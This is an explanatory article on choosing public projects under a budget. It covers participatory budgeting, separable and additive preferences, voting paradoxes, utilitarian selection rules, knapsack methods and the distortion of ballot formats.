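# Budgeted social choice and the selection of a limited set of public projects under separable preferences

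## Choosing a few public projects for everyone

Choosing public projects under a budget is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The group has a list of possible projects, such as parks, bus routes or street repairs. Each project has a cost, and the budget cannot cover them all. The group selects some, and the same selection applies to every member, whether or not they supported it.

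The best-known case is participatory budgeting, in which a city lets its residents decide how to spend part of the public budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1989. Aziz and Shah, in their survey *Participatory Budgeting*, count more than 1,500 municipalities that have since adopted it, with Paris and Madrid each spending at least $100 million a year this way. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, describe the steps that most cities follow. Residents propose projects at local meetings, the city draws up a shortlist of feasible ones and estimates their costs, residents vote, and the city reports back as the work proceeds. Some processes, including the first ones in Brazil, had no vote and chose the projects through a series of meetings. The theory deals almost entirely with the vote and takes the shortlist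 and the costs as given.

### Where the models come from

The problem arose in several disciplines before it arose in participatory budgeting. In political science, Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, observed that social choice theorists had barely addressed the theory of representation. They asked how to elect a body that represents the voters when it debates as well as when it decides, and proposed a method that uses scores from voters' rankings to choose a whole set of representatives. The candidates correspond to projects, and the number of seats corresponds to the budget.

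Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou (1991) studied a club that may admit any number of candidates. They asked which voting procedures never reward a member for misreporting her preferences when those preferences are separable, meaning roughly that whether she wants a given candidate admitted doesn't depend on who else joins. Their club has no budget limit, and such procedures are much harder to find when the number of places is limited.

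Computer scientists came to this problem through work on recommendations. Lu and Boutilier's *Budgeted Social Choice* (2010; second version 2011) considers a company that can manufacture only three variants of a product, a search page with room for 10 links, and a city with $3 million for parks. In each case, someone must choose a few options for a whole population. The 2011 version places such problems on a continuum from a single choice for everybody to a separate choice for each person. Lu and Boutilier assume that each person benefits only from her favorite of the chosen options.

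### Voters, projects and a budget

The model has n voters, m projects and a budget b. Each project p has a cost c(p), and a set W of projects is feasible if its total cost is at most b. A voting rule takes all the ballots and returns a feasible set, or several if they tie. The model funds each project in full or not at all, because a project such as a footbridge is useless if only half of it is built. Some projects do allow partial funding, such as a neighbourhood clean-up that covers 65% of the neighbourhood (an example from Aziz and Shah), and a separate branch of the theory studies budgets that voters can divide in any proportion. The all-or-nothing model is more widely studied and fits most city votes.

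The projects are public in the sense that the group chooses one set W for every voter. A food parcel given to one member is lost to the rest, but a park costs the same whether eight people enjoy it or eight hundred, so people with similar tastes gain from one another's support. However, nobody can take her part of the money and leave. Lu and Boutilier give the example of highways, since a government cannot build a different road to suit each person. A voter whose projects all lose gets nothing out of the budget.

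If all projects cost the same, the budget only limits the number of projects, k, that can be chosen. A town with $2 million can afford any four projects that cost $500,000 each, so k = 4. The selected set is then a committee of size k, and choosing it is formally the same as electing k people to a council. Researchers call this multiwinner voting, and much of the theory deals with it first because it separates the question of whose preferences should count from the question of how a project's cost should matter.

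Unequal costs add another difficulty, as an example from Aziz and Shah shows. A city of 3,000 residents has $7 million. Projects A and B cost $3 million each, and C and D cost $2 million each. Two thousand residents like A and B equally and nothing else, 500 like only C, and 500 like only D. The city can build A and B, which gives 2,000 residents both projects they like but gives the other 1,000 nothing and leaves $1 million unspent. Or it can build A, C and D for exactly $7 million, which gives every resident one project they like, though the 2,000 who like A and B get one instead of two.

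### Ballots and scores

Ideally, a voter would compare all the feasible sets, but there are too many. Warsaw's city-wide vote of 2023 had 138 projects, as Rey and Maly note, and 138 projects form about 3 × 10^41 sets before the budget excludes any. Voters therefore judge single projects on real ballots, which come in three main kinds.

- A **ranking** puts the projects in order, from the one the voter likes best to the one she likes least.
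- An **approval ballot** is a list of the projects she supports. Cities use this kind more than any other.
- A **numerical ballot** attaches a number u(p) of zero or more to each project p, to express how much the project is worth to her. An approval ballot is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1.

Each kind of ballot has a drawback. A ranking doesn't show whether a voter's second choice is nearly as good as her first or far behind it. An approval ballot doesn't show whether she opposes an unmarked project or is indifferent to it, and if the city limits her to, say, five marks, the project may be her sixth favourite. Numerical ballots give the most information but are the hardest to fill in, because voters may not know whether a playground is worth 30 or 40 to them.

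A rule that works with numbers can still use rankings if it converts ranks into scores. The most common conversion is the Borda score, which gives m − k points to the project in position k on a list of m projects. With three projects, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose that three voters rank the projects p, q, r and two voters rank them q, r, p. Project p gets 6 points from its three first places. Project q gets 3 points from the first group and 4 from the second, so it wins with 7, although a majority ranked p first. Borda scores assume that each step down a ranking is an equal loss to the voter, which rankings alone cannot confirm. Other scores are possible as long as a lower rank never earns more points than a higher one. For example, giving 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest counts first choices.

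A voter's ballot may also differ from her preferences. Rey and Maly give two reasons. Almost none of the rules in the literature prevent voters from gaining by voting dishonestly, and even an honest voter may be unable to express her preferences accurately. When a rule computes a voter's satisfaction with W, the result is therefore the organisers' estimate, and the voter might disagree with it.

The estimate also needs an assumption about how voters value sets of projects, since the ballot covers only single projects. One can add up the values of all the selected projects, count only the best one, or do something in between. Much of the research also assumes that an extra project never makes a voter worse off. Aziz and Shah call that assumption questionable because every project uses resources that could have gone elsewhere.

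### Why the best set can be hard to find

When a rule assigns a score to every feasible set of projects, the simplest way to find the winner is to score every set and take the highest. This works for choosing four projects from ten, where there are 210 possible sets, but choosing 20 of Warsaw's 138 projects gives about 6 × 10^23. A good algorithm has to find the best set without looking at most of the others, and for many rules no known algorithm always does so in reasonable time.

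Computer scientists call such a problem NP-hard, meaning that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in the class NP. This class contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, where "quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, the hitting set problem asks whether some k projects would give every voter at least one project that she approves. Anyone can check a proposed set of projects by going through the ballots once, but the problem is NP-hard.

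Most researchers believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons for this belief. Many people have searched for a quick method and failed, and, more persuasively, finding one would make every problem in NP easy.

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted a stronger belief, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm beats that bound but is still far from fast. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it brings no improvement for NP problems in general. For example, it does not help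 with Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to an exact target. A city faces this problem when it asks whether any set of projects would use up its budget exactly.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as votes grow larger, and a computer can often find the exact best set for a vote of ordinary size. When it cannot, one may use a faster method with a proven approximation ratio, which limits how much worse its result can be than the best one. A method with a ratio of 3/4 always returns a set with at least three quarters of the best possible score. For problems that minimize something, such as total travelling distance, the ratio is above 1, and a ratio of 3 means the total is at most three times the smallest possible.

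Such a guarantee applies to the total score, not to which residents benefit. In the city with $7 million, if a set's score is the number of its projects that each resident likes, added up over all residents, then A and B together score 4,000, and A, C and D score 3,000. A method with a ratio of 3/4 could return either set, but the 1,000 residents who like only C or D would get one project they like from the second set and none from the first.

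### Sixteen voters and four places

Choosing between sets of projects is difficult even when computation is no obstacle. Suppose a town of 16 voters can afford four projects from a list of ten that all cost the same. Eight voters approve a1, a2, a3 and a4. Five approve b1, b2, b3 and b4. Two approve only c1, and one approves only d1. Projects with the same letter have the same supporters, so only the number selected from each letter matters, and the 210 possible sets fall into 16 types. There are arguments for at least five of these types.

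| Committee | Approved projects for each a-voter (8) | Each b-voter (5) | Each c-voter (2) | The d-voter (1) | Approvals in total | Voters with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| a1, a2, a3, b1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 13 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 13 |
| a1, a2, b1, c1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 15 |
| a1, b1, c1, d1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

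The first committee can be defended on the grounds that each of its projects has more supporters than any project left out, but it spends the whole budget on half the town. The last committee gives every voter at least one project they support, but it spends as much on a project that one person wants as on a project that eight people want. Those eight are half the voters and get a quarter of the places.

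Between these extremes, one might allot places in proportion to the number of supporters. Four places for 16 voters is one place for every four people, so the eight a-voters have a claim to two places and the five b-voters to one, with one b-voter left over. This settles a1, a2 and b1. No project has the support of all four remaining people (the leftover b-voter, the two c-voters and the d-voter), so it is not obvious which project should take the last place. It could go to a3, whose eight supporters already have two projects each, to b2, whose five supporters have one each, or to c1, whose two supporters have none.

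The example is easier than a real vote because nobody in it approves projects from two groups. Residents who want both a cycle path and a library belong to overlapping groups, so group sizes alone no longer show what each group is owed. Even in the example, the choice for the fourth place depends on how much a third project is worth to people who already have two, compared with a first project for people who have none, and approval ballots alone don't show this.

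## Separable and additive preferences over sets of projects

The town of 16 voters cannot choose its fourth project without assuming how each voter's opinions of single projects combine into preferences over sets. The usual assumptions are separability and additivity. Additivity is stronger, and the difference matters whenever the number of projects that can be chosen is limited.

### Definitions

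Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, define separable and additive preferences for a voter who ranks every set of projects, including the empty set ∅, without ties.

- Her preference is **additive** if one can give each project p a number u(p), positive or negative, so that she prefers a set X to a set Y exactly when the numbers in X have a larger sum than the numbers in Y.
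- Her preference is **separable** if, for every set X and every project y outside X, she prefers X together with y to X alone exactly when she prefers {y} to ∅.

A voter with separable preferences divides the projects into good ones, which she prefers to nothing, and bad ones. For her, adding a good project improves any set, and adding a bad one makes any set worse.

Every additive preference is separable. For any set X and any project y outside it, adding y to X changes the sum by u(y), so the voter prefers X ∪ {y} to X exactly when u(y) is positive. When X is empty, this means she prefers {y} to ∅ exactly when u(y) is positive. She therefore prefers X ∪ {y} to X exactly when she prefers {y} to ∅, which is the definition of separability.

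Ranking sets by how many approved projects they contain fits the additive form, with u(p) = 1 for each project a voter approves and 0 for the rest, except that it produces ties between sets. When ties are possible, separability means that adding a given project always improves a set, always worsens it or never makes a difference. Some scoring rules are also called separable, but this means that the rule scores each project without regard to the others selected, whatever the voters' preferences.

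If the group can afford every project, a voter with separable preferences can vote yes or no on each one without considering which others will pass, because her favourite set contains all the good projects and none of the bad ones. Without separability, her best vote on one project may depend on the others. According to *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021), voting on each candidate separately works well only if the voters have separable preferences.

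### A separable ranking that is not additive

The converse fails once there are three projects. Barberà and colleagues give this ranking of the sets that one can form from x, y and z, from best to worst:

xyz, yz, xz, xy, x, y, z, ∅

Each of the 12 ways to add one project to one of these sets gives a set that the voter ranks higher, so the ranking is separable. But it is not additive. If it were, u(x) > u(y) because she prefers x to y, and u(y) + u(z) > u(x) + u(z) because she prefers yz to xz. The second inequality implies u(y) > u(x), which contradicts the first.

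Such a ranking is plausible. Let x be a bus line, y a cycle path along the same road and z a bike-hire station. Suppose a resident values them individually at 6, 4 and 2. The bus line and the cycle path serve the same trips, so she values the two together at only 7. The cycle path and the hire station make each other more useful, so she values that pair at 10. The bus line and the hire station are largely unrelated, and she values them together at 8. She values all three at 11. These values put the eight sets in the order above.

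Barberà and colleagues also describe the difference geometrically. Each set is a corner of a cube with one dimension for each project, and opposite faces separate the sets that include a given project from those that do not. An additive preference must order the corners of opposite faces the same way. The resident's preference does not, because including the hire station changes the order of the other two projects.

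| Her order | Other projects, if there is no hire station | Other projects, if there is a hire station |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Bus line and cycle path | Bus line and cycle path |
| Second | Bus line | Cycle path |
| Third | Cycle path | Bus line |
| Worst | Neither | Neither |

### What a ranking of single projects says about pairs

Suppose the three projects cost the same and the town can afford two. The resident's two best single projects are the bus line and the cycle path, but together they are her worst pair. Her best pair is the cycle path and the hire station, the two projects she ranks lowest individually.

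This cannot happen under additivity. If a set of k projects leaves out a project with a higher value than one it contains, swapping the two raises the sum. The best set of size k therefore consists of the k projects with the highest values, and a ranking of single projects is enough to find it. That ranking doesn't determine every comparison between sets, however. A voter who ranks four projects in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 may prefer the pair 1 and 4 to the pair 2 and 3 (with values of 10, 5, 4 and 1, for example) or the reverse (with values of 10, 9, 8 and 1).

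When the number of places is fixed, one can also define separability by exchanges. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) do this for elected assemblies in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*. They require that if a voter would rather fill the last place with candidate a than with candidate b given one set of other members, she would do so given any other set. The resulting ranking of candidates does identify the best assembly. The resident with the cycle path meets the condition for pairs, since with three projects each exchange has only one possible companion. She prefers the hire station to the cycle path next to the bus line, the hire station to the bus line next to the cycle path, and the cycle path to the bus line next to the hire station. Her ranking by exchanges is therefore hire station, cycle path, bus line, the reverse of her ranking of single projects. A ballot that asks people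 to rank projects "in order of preference" does not specify which of the two rankings they should give.

Barberà and colleagues find that when some sets of projects are infeasible, there can be far fewer strategy-proof voting rules for separable preferences than for additive ones. Under a strategy-proof rule, no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Substitutes, complements and balance

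Two parks on the same street are substitutes, since either one reduces the need for the other. Suppose that a resident values either park at 5, both at 6, and a library elsewhere at 3. She prefers a park to the library, but once the town has one park, she prefers the library to a second park. Her preference is separable, because every project helps, but it is not additive. But if the second park would take the last parking spaces, she might want only one park. Each park is then good without the other but bad with it, so her preference is not separable either. A voter who uses only her favourite project, as in Lu and Boutilier's model, is an extreme case of substitution, since a second park that she likes less adds nothing for her.

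A bus line and its terminus are complements. A resident may prefer an empty site to a terminus without buses, because it would waste land, but want the terminus if the line runs. Her preference is then not separable. If the terminus had some use of its own, perhaps as a shelter, her preference could again be separable without being additive. A city can avoid this problem by listing the line and the terminus as one project.

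Preferences about the balance of the whole set are harder to handle, because they don't concern any one pair of projects. Crisman (2022), in *Structured Voting for Structured Committees*, gives the example of friends at a festival who want to attend one sporting event, one play and one concert. One of them might want all three outdoors or all three indoors and strongly dislike any mixture. Whether this person likes the idea of an outdoor play depends on the other two choices. A voter who wants a city's projects spread over several districts has a similar preference.

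### Two elections at Wheaton College

The best-known evidence on how often real voters have such preferences comes from Wheaton College in Massachusetts. In 1992 its faculty elected a committee to search for a new president, with one member each from arts and humanities, natural sciences, and social sciences. Lee (2010) describes the procedure in *Understanding Voting for Committees Using Wreath Products*. A first ballot reduced the candidates to two from each division, and on the final ballot each voter chose one candidate from each division. All three winners were men. Wheaton had been a women's college until four years earlier, and the college disapproved of the result almost unanimously.

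Ratliff and Saari (2014) make the stronger claim, in *Complexities of electing diverse committees*, that every voter wanted gender diversity and voted accordingly. But the 1992 ballots recorded only choices between individuals, so we can't infer from them how each voter would have ranked the possible committees.

The college collected that information in 2003, when it needed another search committee. It again reduced the field to two candidates per division, which left 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible committees, and asked voters to rank all eight. A Borda count of these rankings elected two women and one man.

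Thomas Ratliff, who worked at the college, examined the 2003 ballots. His main finding, as Barcelo and colleagues summarise it in *Algebraic Voting Theory*, was that for more than half of the voters, the first-choice and last-choice committees shared at least one member. No voter with separable preferences would produce such a ballot. If Ann is on the favourite committee of a voter with separable preferences, the voter must prefer her to the other candidate from her division, since otherwise swapping them would improve the committee. Replacing Ann on the last-choice committee would therefore make it worse, so she cannot be on it. The same holds for every member of the favourite committee, so with two candidates per division, the worst committee must consist of the three people missing from the best one.

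The finding probably understates the number of voters without separable preferences, because a voter can also violate separability in the middle of her ranking. On the other hand, some voters may have ordered their lowest committees carelessly, and the people of Wheaton had a particular reason to care about the composition of this committee. The data show that most voters in a real election can have non-separable preferences, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in votes on playgrounds and street repairs.

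Ranking all the committees worked at Wheaton because there were only eight. Lee points out that five departments with three candidates each would produce 243 committees, and that voters could hardly order the middle of such a list with any confidence. Several methods ask for less:

- Voters name only their favourite committee, and the organisers assume that they like other committees less the more members differ. This is easy for voters but uses very little of what they think, as *Ranking Sets of Objects* notes.
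- Voters approve a group of candidates, and each approves every committee that contains enough of that group. A voter who wants A and B only if C is absent still has no way to say so.
- Voters describe how their preferences for one candidate depend on others, using a formal notation such as a CP-net. This can express a great deal, but voters must first learn the notation.

### A combination nobody voted for

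Majority votes on single projects can select a set of projects that no voter voted for, even if every voter's preferences are separable. Suppose that three voters decide on three projects, each by a yes-or-no majority vote, without a budget limit. The first voter wants only the first two projects and votes YYN. The others vote YNY and NYY. Every project passes by two votes to one, so the outcome is YYY. Votes like these could have produced Wheaton's result in 1992. If Y stands for a man and N for a woman, each of the three voters chooses two men and one woman, but together they elect three men.

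Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker study this problem, also known as the paradox of multiple elections. It occurs when the combination that wins item by item receives the fewest ballots, or ties for the fewest. This is impossible with two yes-or-no items. If YY wins, then YY and YN ballots together outnumber NY and NN, and YY and NY ballots together outnumber YN and NN. Adding these inequalities shows that YY ballots outnumber NN ballots, so YY can't come last. With four items the paradox can take a more extreme form. If, among 11 voters, two vote for each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY and three vote for NNNN, then YYYY wins every item by six votes to five, even though nobody voted for it and its opposite, NNNN, received the most ballots.

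Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters decided on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter chose the winning side on all 28. This is not very surprising, because 28 propositions allow about 268 million yes-no combinations, so more than 99% of them were bound to receive no votes. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot make a better test. The winning combination was YNY (yes, no, yes), although fewer than 6% of the voters chose it and it came fifth of the eight combinations. YYY had 26% and NNN had 25%. We can't tell from these figures whether the people who voted YYY saw the bonds as a package or simply liked each one.

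Brams and colleagues point out that voters don't necessarily prefer another combination to one that is nobody's first choice. In the example with three voters, separability implies that a majority prefers YYY, which received no votes, to each combination that did. YYN differs from YYY only in the third project, which the second and third voters both want, so both prefer YYY. In the same way, two of the three voters prefer YYY to YNY, and two prefer it to NYY.

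Brams and colleagues also prove that voting item by item is equivalent to scoring whole combinations. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every item on which they agree and subtracts one for every item on which they differ, and the combination with the most points wins. In the example, YYY receives one point from each voter, or 3 in total. YYN receives 3 points from the first voter and −1 from each of the others, or 1 in total. Item-by-item voting thus treats every voter as having additive preferences and caring equally about every item.

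### When everyone prefers a different outcome

Benoît and Kornhauser give an example in which voters care about some offices more than others. Three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief from two candidates each, with the same pattern of votes as YYN, YNY and NYY. Each voter supports two of the three winners but cares most about the office in which her candidate lost. All three may then prefer the assembly made up of the three losers.

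Suppose each of three voters supports two of three projects and opposes the third. If each voter gains 1 from each project she supports and loses 3 from the one she opposes, funding all three (YYY) is worth 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 to every voter, and funding none (NNN) is worth 0. These preferences are additive, so the problem arises even without substitutes, complements or a concern for balance. If each voter lost only 1 from the project she opposes, all three would prefer YYY to NNN. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these ballots can choose correctly between YYY and NNN in both.

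Benoît and Kornhauser call a rule efficient if there is never another outcome that every voter prefers to the one it chooses. They consider rules that fill each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat. A yes-or-no vote on a project is a seat with two candidates, "build" and "do not build". If there are at least three seats, or two seats with at least three candidates for one of them, the only efficient rule of this kind is a dictatorship, under which one person's favourites win every seat. The result applies to votes that require a two-thirds majority and to rules that give some voters more weight than others. It does not apply to two yes-or-no projects with an odd number of voters, where the majorities that decide the two projects must share at least one voter, who gets her favourite outcome.

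The theorem shows that every other rule of this kind fails for some preferences, but not how often. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that in an election with thousands or millions of voters, almost every outcome will be somebody's favourite, so it is very unlikely that all voters would prefer a different one. They argue that the theorem is still a reason for doubt, because a rule that can't guarantee efficiency gives little reason to expect a desirable outcome. The worst results require non-separable preferences. In one of their examples, four equal groups of voters fill two seats and elect the assembly that every voter ranks last. This can't happen with separable preferences, because anyone who voted for one of the winners would prefer the elected assembly to the same one with her least preferred candidate in that winner's seat.

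In a vote on a limited number of projects, unlike in these elections, the projects compete for the same places. Benoît and Kornhauser have no equally general theorem for this case, but they give an example with six candidates, three places and three equal-sized groups. The table shows the groups' rankings, with one possible set of values added.

| Value to each voter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
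|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 8 | D | F | E |
| 7 | E | D | F |
| 6 | F | E | D |
| 0 | C | A | B |

A, B and C win if each voter has one, two or three votes. They also win under the Borda count, where each receives 9 points from every three voters (one from each group), against 6 each for D, E and F. But every voter values A, B and C together at 10 + 9 + 0 = 19, and D, E and F at 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. The Borda count gives every step in the ranking equal weight, although a voter's value falls by 6 between fifth place and last and by 1 at every other step. If voters reported these values honestly and the rule added them up, D, E and F would win with 21 points each, against 19 each for A, B and C.

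## Maximizing the sum of utilities

The most direct way to turn additive utilities into a decision is to add up all the voters' values, as in the example with six candidates. Economists call the sum of all voters' utilities for an outcome its utilitarian social welfare, or total welfare for short. A rule that maximizes total welfare gives a unit of benefit the same weight whoever receives it, and ignores how many people end up with nothing.

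### The top-k rule

Let u_i(p) be voter i's value for project p, and let s(p) be the total of these values over all voters. With additive utilities, the total welfare of a set W is

Σ_i Σ_{p in W} u_i(p) = Σ_{p in W} Σ_i u_i(p) = Σ_{p in W} s(p).

Adding the utilities voter by voter gives the same total as adding them project by project. Each project p therefore contributes a fixed amount, s(p), whatever else the group selects.

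If all projects cost the same and the group can afford k of them, a best set consists of the k projects with the highest totals. As with a single voter who has additive preferences, replacing a selected project p with an excluded project q that has a higher total raises total welfare by s(q) − s(p), so a best set never excludes a project with a higher total than one it includes. If several projects tie for the last place, the choice among them doesn't affect total welfare.

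The top-k rule selects the k projects with the highest total utility, which avoids a search through all possible sets. To choose 20 of Warsaw's 138 projects, a computer only needs to compute 138 totals and sort them.

In the town of 16 voters, the rule selects a1, a2, a3 and a4, a committee with 32 approvals in which half the voters approve no project. The size of the lead makes no difference. If only six people supported the a-projects and five supported the b-projects, the rule would still select all four a-projects.

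### Scoring rules that judge each project separately

When voters submit rankings, the top-k rule needs a way to convert positions into points. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, compare several rules that do this, three of which simply select the k candidates with the most points:

- The **single non-transferable vote** (SNTV) gives one point for a first place and none for any other.
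- **Bloc** gives one point for each of the top k places.
- **k-Borda** uses Borda scores.

A rule is separable if the points for each position do not depend on the other members of the committee or on the committee size k. SNTV and k-Borda are separable. Bloc is only weakly separable, because the number of positions that earn a point grows with k.

This difference shows when the budget grows. Suppose four voters rank three projects a-b-c, b-c-a, a-c-b and c-b-a. If the group can afford one project, Bloc counts first places and selects a, which has two. If it can afford two, Bloc counts the top two places and selects b and c, which have three points each, while a still has two. Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule never drops a project in this way exactly when it always takes the top k from a ranking of the projects that does not depend on k. (If there are ties, there may be several such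 rankings.) Every separable rule selects projects from such a ranking.

| Property | SNTV | Bloc | k-Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger committee keeps the members of the smaller one | Yes | No | Yes |
| A candidate whom at least n/k voters rank first always wins a place | Yes | No | No |
| If a majority ranks the same k candidates above all others, those k win | No | Yes | No |
| A committee that wins in two separate groups of voters also wins when they vote together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

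Under Bloc, 51% of the voters can fill every place if they agree on a list. k-Borda can leave out a voter's favourite even when there is room for everyone's. Suppose two voters must choose two of four projects, and one ranks them b-c-d-a while the other ranks them a-c-d-b. Project c gets 4 points and a and b get 3 each, so k-Borda selects c and only one of the favourites. SNTV would select a and b, but it ignores everything below first place, so a large group that splits its first places among many similar projects can lose to a smaller group.

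### Projects with different costs

The exchange argument fails when costs differ, because the group may not be able to afford the swap. The problem is then to maximize the sum of s(p) over the selected projects while keeping their total cost within b. This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants to pack the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) treats this problem as central to participatory budgeting, but notes that a city, unlike the hiker, doesn't know what each item is worth and must work it out from ballots.

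A natural method is the greedy rule, which goes through the projects in order of value per dollar and funds each one that fits within the remaining budget. Its total value can be far below the best possible. Suppose a town has $100,000 and two possible projects, a playground that costs $100,000 and has 900 approvals, and a bench that costs $10,000 and has 100. The bench has 10 approvals per $1,000 and the playground has 9, so the rule funds the bench first, which leaves too little money for the playground. The result is 100 approvals instead of 900, with $90,000 unspent.

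A simple repair is to take the better of the greedy result and the most valuable single project. This always achieves at least half of the maximum. To prove it, let q be the first project on the list that does not fit, and consider an imaginary plan that funds every project before q and as much of q as the remaining money would pay for. This plan spends every dollar at the best available rate, so no real plan can beat it. But it is worth no more than the projects before q plus the whole of q, so either those earlier projects together or q alone must be worth at least half of the maximum. Rey and Maly note that the usual guarantee for greedy rules depends on this extra comparison.

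It's also possible to find the exact optimum without trying every set. Faliszewski and Talmon (2018), in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods*, use dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. Let T(i, z) be the lowest cost at which some set of the first i projects has exactly z approvals in total. The cheapest such set either leaves out project i or includes it, so

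T(i, z) = the smaller of T(i − 1, z) and T(i − 1, z − s(i)) + c(i).

In the city with $7 million, A and B cost $3 million each and have 2,000 approvals each, while C and D cost $2 million each and have 500 approvals each. The 16 sets of projects have only nine different combinations of total approvals and total cost. The highest is 5,000 approvals for $10 million, followed by 4,500 for $8 million and 4,000 for $6 million. The city can't afford the first two, so the best set is A and B.

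The table is never very large, because n voters who each approve at most m projects can give at most nm approvals. With 138 projects and 100,000 voters, it has at most about 1.9 billion entries, which a computer can handle. The problem becomes NP-hard when the values can be arbitrarily large, but a second version of the table works for any values. It lists the highest value the city can reach for each amount of money. If costs are multiples of $1,000, a budget of $7 million has only 7,000 steps. Faliszewski and Talmon therefore call the hardness weak, meaning that it arises only when both the costs and the values are very long numbers.

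A drawback of exact optimization is that a larger budget can replace every selected project. Suppose four projects cost $2, $3, $3 and $5 million and are approved by 2, 3, 3 and 5 voters respectively. With $6 million, the best choice is the two projects that cost $3 million each, with 6 approvals in total. With $7 million, it is the other two, with 7 approvals. Under the top-k rule with equal costs, a larger budget never removes a project.

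### Counting projects or counting dollars

An approval ballot doesn't show how much more a voter values a swimming pool than a bench, so maximizing the sum of utilities requires an assumption about how much voters value each approved project. Approval utility counts each approved project as 1. Cost utility counts it as the project's cost, on the theory that expensive projects bring larger benefits.

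Suppose a town has $1 million to spend. A pool costs all of it and has 400 supporters. Five small projects cost $200,000 each and have 150 supporters each, and nobody supports more than one of the six. The table shows the total welfare of each option under these two assumptions and under two compromises that Rey and Maly list. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Value of an approved project | Pool | Five small projects |
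|---|---|---|
| 1 (approval utility) | 400 | 750 |
| Its cost (cost utility) | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Square root of its cost | 12,649 | 10,607 |
| Natural logarithm of 1 + its cost | 2,764 | 3,977 |

The pool wins under two of the four assumptions and loses under the other two. Under the logarithm, the result also depends on the unit of money. With costs in millions, the pool wins by 277 to 137.

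Both main assumptions also create odd incentives. Suppose that A and B each cost $100,000, which is the whole budget, and have 50 and 49 supporters. A wins under cost utility. If its promoters cut its cost to $90,000, its total utility falls from $5 million to $4.5 million, below B's $4.9 million, and it loses. Under approval utility, a discount never hurts a project, as Faliszewski and Talmon show, but splitting a project can help it win. A $100,000 skate park with 100 supporters loses to a rival at the same price with 150. If its promoters submit it as two halves for $50,000 each and the same people approve both, it gets 200 approvals and wins.

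Most cities use a greedy rule that funds projects in order of their number of approvals and skips those that no longer fit the budget. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) calls this approval voting. It is the greedy rule for cost utility, because a project's total value is then its approvals times its cost, and its value per dollar is its number of approvals. The greedy rule for approval utility would divide approvals by cost, which favours cheap projects. Rey and Maly find neither assumption convincing, since voters rarely value a cheap and an expensive project equally or in exact proportion to their costs.

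### What the sum takes for granted

Adding up utilities only makes sense if one voter's 5 means the same as another's. Ballots don't guarantee this, and a voter who writes 1,000 where others write 10 would count as much as a hundred of them. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's values for the projects add up to 1. Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, justify the assumption as a matter of fairness among voters. They suggest that voters imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects.

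This assumption can change which projects win. Suppose each of the town's 16 voters divides one unit equally among the projects she approves. An a-voter then values each of her four projects at 1/4, and a c-voter values c1 at 1. The totals are 8 × 1/4 = 2 for each a-project, 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 for each b-project, 2 for c1 and 1 for d1. The four a-projects and c1 now tie for four places, so c1 may replace one of the a-projects, although the ballots are the same. Voters who approve many projects have less influence over each one, whether or not they care less about it.

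Maximizing the sum also requires knowing voters' actual values, which most ballots don't reveal. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options, *a* and *b*. Half of the n voters rank *a* first and half rank *b* first, so a rule has no reason to prefer either. But the voters who ranked *a* first may be almost indifferent, with a value of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a value of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. Total welfare is then about n/4 for *a* and 3n/4 for *b*, so a rule that picks *a* achieves only about a third of the maximum.

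The **distortion** of a voting rule measures this loss in the worst case. It is the largest possible ratio, over all ballots and all utilities that could have produced them, of the highest total welfare any feasible set achieves to the total welfare of the set the rule chooses. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always choose a set with the highest total welfare. If the rule uses chance, the ratio uses the expected welfare of its choice.

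### Four ballots compared

Benadè and colleagues use distortion to compare ballot formats. For each format they ask how low the distortion of the best possible rule is, assuming that utilities are additive and that each voter's values add up to 1. They consider four formats:

- A **knapsack vote** names the set of projects that the voter would choose if she had the whole budget to spend.
- A **ranking by value** orders the projects by how much she likes them.
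- A **ranking by value for money** orders them by value divided by cost.
- A **threshold approval vote** marks every project whose value to her is at least some number t. With t = 1/10, for example, she marks each project that would receive at least 100 of her 1,000 points.

The table shows how the distortion grows with the number of projects m, leaving out constant factors.

| Format | Rules that may use chance | Rules that may not |
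|---|---|---|
| Knapsack vote | m | Between 2^m/√m and m × 2^m |
| Ranking by value | Between √m and √m × log m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | Between √m and √m × log m | No limit |
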